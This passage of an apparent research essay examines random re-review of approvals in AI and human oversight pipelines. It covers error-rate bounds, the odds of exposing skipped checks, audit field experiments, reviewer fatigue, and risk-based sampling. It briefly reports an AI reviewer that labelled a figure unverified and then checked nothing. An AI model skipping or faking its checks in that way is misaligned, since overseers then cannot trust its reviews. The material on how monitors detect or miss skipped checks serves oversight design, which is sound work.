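Statisticians call this the rule of three, because for any large sample with no errors found, the upper limit on the error rate is about three divided by the sample size. The rule assumes that the claims were drawn at random and that errors in one claim don't affect errors in another. It also covers only errors the reviewer can detect. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the limit for all errors rises to 0.75%. If the handler and the reviewer are copies of the same AI model, the true rate could be far higher, because they share blind spots. Reviewers can be tested with planted cases to measure what share of errors they catch.

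*Counting the Bandages* applies the rule to an AI that drafted short financial briefs. The model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. At the costs assumed in the experiment, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong, so full checks could have stopped. But the briefs covered only 20 sets of company accounts, so they were not 140 independent tests.

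To calculate the handler's miss rate, the insurer also needs to know how many errors he caught. If he rejected 400 wrong claims and approved another 100 wrong ones, he missed 100 out of 500, or 20%. Some of his rejections will have been mistakes, which is another reason to include rejected claims in the sample.

A sample of 500 is too small to show gradual changes. If the number of wrong claims doubled from 100 to 200, the reviewer would find eight errors on average instead of four. An insurer that raised the alarm at eight would miss the doubling nearly half the time, and would also raise it in about one in 20 samples when nothing had changed.

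A serious breakdown shows up much sooner. The number of re-reviews needed to find at least one failure is ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f), where P is the desired chance of finding one and f is the share of cases that would fail. The table combines figures from Bodkin and colleagues with a row for the insurance example, where 0.8% of approvals contain a detectable error:

| Share of cases that would fail | Reviews for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
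|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.8% | 87 | 287 | 574 |

### How often it exposes a skipped check

Random escalation might also give earlier reviewers a reason to look. Take a checker who receives claims of which 1% are wrong, and who approves one without opening it. The insurer finds out only if the claim is wrong, the draw picks it and the fresh reviewer spots the error:

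0.01 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0004, or once in 2,500 claims

At 100 claims a day, the checker could skip every check for an average of five weeks before anyone found a missed error. That one error would be weak evidence of skipping, because careful checkers miss some too.

If 2% of the claims are planted errors, a checker who skips the checks will be caught about once every 50 claims, or twice a day. The software has a record of which claims are planted, so a skipped check can be detected without the claim being drawn for a second review or another person noticing the error. This assumes that the checker can't recognise the planted claims and always approves a claim when skipping the check.

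Random re-reviews would expose far more skipped checks if they tested whether the checker had examined the claim as well as whether the decision was right. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which staff must explain, without AI help, what a piece of work does and why they made their choices. Similarly, the insurer could ring the checker soon after a randomly drawn approval and ask why the claim was payable. With one claim in 20 drawn, these calls could expose up to one in 20 skipped checks, even when the claim was good. Nobody has tested these audits yet, and a busy checker who did examine a routine file may forget it within an hour.

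### Whether announced audits change behaviour

The best-known field experiment on announced audits, Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken told villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and compared what the work should have cost with what each village said it had spent.

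In the villages with a normal chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in those expecting a guaranteed audit. The reduction was about eight percentage points across different ways of measuring it. The threat itself seems to have worked, because the effect was similar in villages that the auditors had not yet visited when the engineers came.

However, the experiment compared a guaranteed audit with a 4% chance of one, so it doesn't show that a 5% chance of re-review would do much. Villages with the 4% chance still lost more than a quarter of the money. Even the guaranteed audits mostly found faults in procedure, such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Officials facing a guaranteed audit also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. If an insurer's re-reviews always cover the same few points,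 its checkers might likewise neglect the others.

A later experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to an approval pipeline because it involved rechecking the work of other checkers. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed the audit system for half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Everyone knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked by independent engineers, who came unannounced. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

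Among the factories that kept the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%, and the factories under it went on to pollute less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better auditors can't explain the result.

The four changes came as a package, so nobody knows how much the random rechecks contributed. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay caused part of the improvement. A recheck was also much more likely to expose a skipped measurement than the insurer's draw is to expose a skipped check. An invented reading will usually differ from the true one, while 99 out of 100 claims are fine whether or not the checker reads them.

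Both experiments mainly studied dishonesty, and their implications for attention are less clear. The prospect of a recheck can persuade a reviewer to open a file, but it won't help them see an error they are already looking at. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. Cymek found that expecting individual feedback removed the loss of effort in shared monitoring. Together, these findings suggest that some inattention responds to incentives, but it is unclear whether a small chance of re-review is enough.

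Giving an AI reviewer an accurate error rate can change how hard it checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer left a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs when its prompt understated the error rate, and in none when the prompt gave the true rate. A warning that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. An operator who re-reviews a random sample of approved decisions can measure the error rate and put it in the prompt.

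### How much a reviewer can handle

Random draws often go to the same people who deal with every other escalated case. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when those people get tired. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which ought to need approval or be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model scored the risk of each action, and those above a chosen score went to an imaginary reviewer. After ℓ reviews, this reviewer's reliability was

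r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review. From the 65th review onwards, the reviewer catches only 20%.

| Capacity before tiring | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
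|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer could handle 25 actions, escalating everything was worse than escalating 64%. The extra reviews went mostly to lower-risk actions and tired the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrived. But even the best policy escalated about 80 actions, well over that capacity, because a tired reviewer who catches 20% is better than no reviewer.

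Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it. The result depends on that assumption, because if the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, escalating everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session. They blocked fewer after 50 prompts, which is consistent with Turan's model. Turan also deliberately chose difficult actions, so Turan's percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work.

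It still seems wise to limit re-reviews to the number people can do carefully. If one reviewer can carefully check 25 claims a day, that is enough for a 5% sample of 500 daily approvals. If approvals double, the insurer should halve the percentage or find another reviewer. It should also wait for more results before drawing conclusions, because 25 clean re-reviews show only that the rate of detectable errors is probably below 11%. One reviewer would need 20 working days to reach the 500 re-reviews in the earlier example.

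For AI agents, reviewing a random sample of approvals can easily become most of the human work. In OpenAI's example of an agent that took 10,000 actions, the automatic reviewer approved 713 requests and left three for a person. Sending 5% of those approvals to the same person would give them about 36 more to review.

### Random or risk-based selection

When reviewers' time is so limited, spending it on the cases most likely to be wrong can achieve much more than choosing cases at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with pollution inspections in Gujarat. The regulator doubled its inspections of some factories but had to assign the extra visits at random, and those factories complied only slightly more. When the regulator could choose, it visited half of the factories less than once a year and the ones it expected to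 be dirtiest as many as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a model that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

An insurer has similar clues, such as an unusually large bill or a new customer. If the riskiest 5% of its approvals contained 30 of the 100 wrong claims, re-reviewing them would catch 24 errors instead of four. But the insurer couldn't use those 24 to estimate how many errors remain among the other 9,500 approvals, and it would miss any error that its risk score can't detect. In the money-laundering pipeline, if neither the judge nor the wallet rule flagged an illicit payment, a person would review it only if it was selected at random.

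The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer Americans buy food, uses both methods. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households. Auditors recheck each household's file, interview the household and collect new information to check whether the payments were right. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. Many states therefore use risk scores to choose cases for another check before they pay.

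Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a further step in which a language model reads each file and flags possible mistakes for a person to check. Review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined the scores with AI flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that people would correct 80% of the real errors flagged, at five minutes per flag. Without a flag, they would need ten minutes to check one part of a case and would succeed half the time. The combined review remained cheaper under many other assumptions, but AI flagging is still largely unproven on real SNAP cases.

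Even here, the targeted checks depend on the random ones. The risk model in the simulation learned from the results of earlier random samples, and a state would need new samples to find out whether the AI's flags had reduced its error rate. The AI also couldn't flag wages from a job the applicant never mentioned, but an auditor who interviews the household again might learn about it. Similarly, the insurer's fresh reviewer should sometimes phone the plumber, because rereading the file won't reveal that a convincing bill is fake.

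Random samples contain few errors to learn from. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects. Missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with extra high-risk cases gives a steadier estimate, provided the organisation weights the results to match the real mix of cases.

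A sensible plan would split the 500 re-reviews, with perhaps 400 chosen by risk and 100 at random. Finding no errors in the random 100 would show only that the rate of detectable errors is below about 3%, so the insurer would have to combine random results from several months to estimate the rate more precisely. The reviewer should receive both kinds in one queue, with nothing to tell them apart. If the reviewer knows that a claim was chosen for its risk score, the score can influence the review much as an earlier verdict would.

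### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of random escalation in an AI approval pipeline, with either human or AI reviewers. The Gujarat rechecks come closest, but they were part of a larger reform and involved no AI. The experiment by Ezaki and colleagues tested only whether models can make the random draw.

An insurer with enough staff could run the missing test, which would separate the effect of expecting a recheck from the effect of learning from one. It would randomly assign 90 checkers to three groups and have fresh reviewers recheck 5% of everyone's approvals. The first group would not know about the rechecks. The second would know about them but not hear the results. The third would know about them and hear about each error they had let through.

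Real errors would be too rare to measure the difference between the groups, so the insurer should plant errors in 1% of each group's claims and give the checkers no feedback on them. Detecting a rise in the share caught from 60% to 70% would take about 350 planted errors per group if every result were independent. Because one checker's results will resemble each other, 20 for each of the 30 checkers, or 600 per group, would be safer. At 100 claims a day per checker, that takes 20 working days. The insurer should also count needless objections and keep the test going for several months, because a warning that never seems to lead to anything may soon lose its effect.

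The insurer could run the same files through an AI checker twice, with and without a notice in the prompt that a random share of approvals will be rechecked. It could also show the checker's approval to half of the fresh reviewers and hide it from the rest, to measure how much hiding it helps. If neither human nor AI checkers catch more errors when they are told about the rechecks, the insurer should choose the size of its random sample purely for measurement and find another way to improve their checking.
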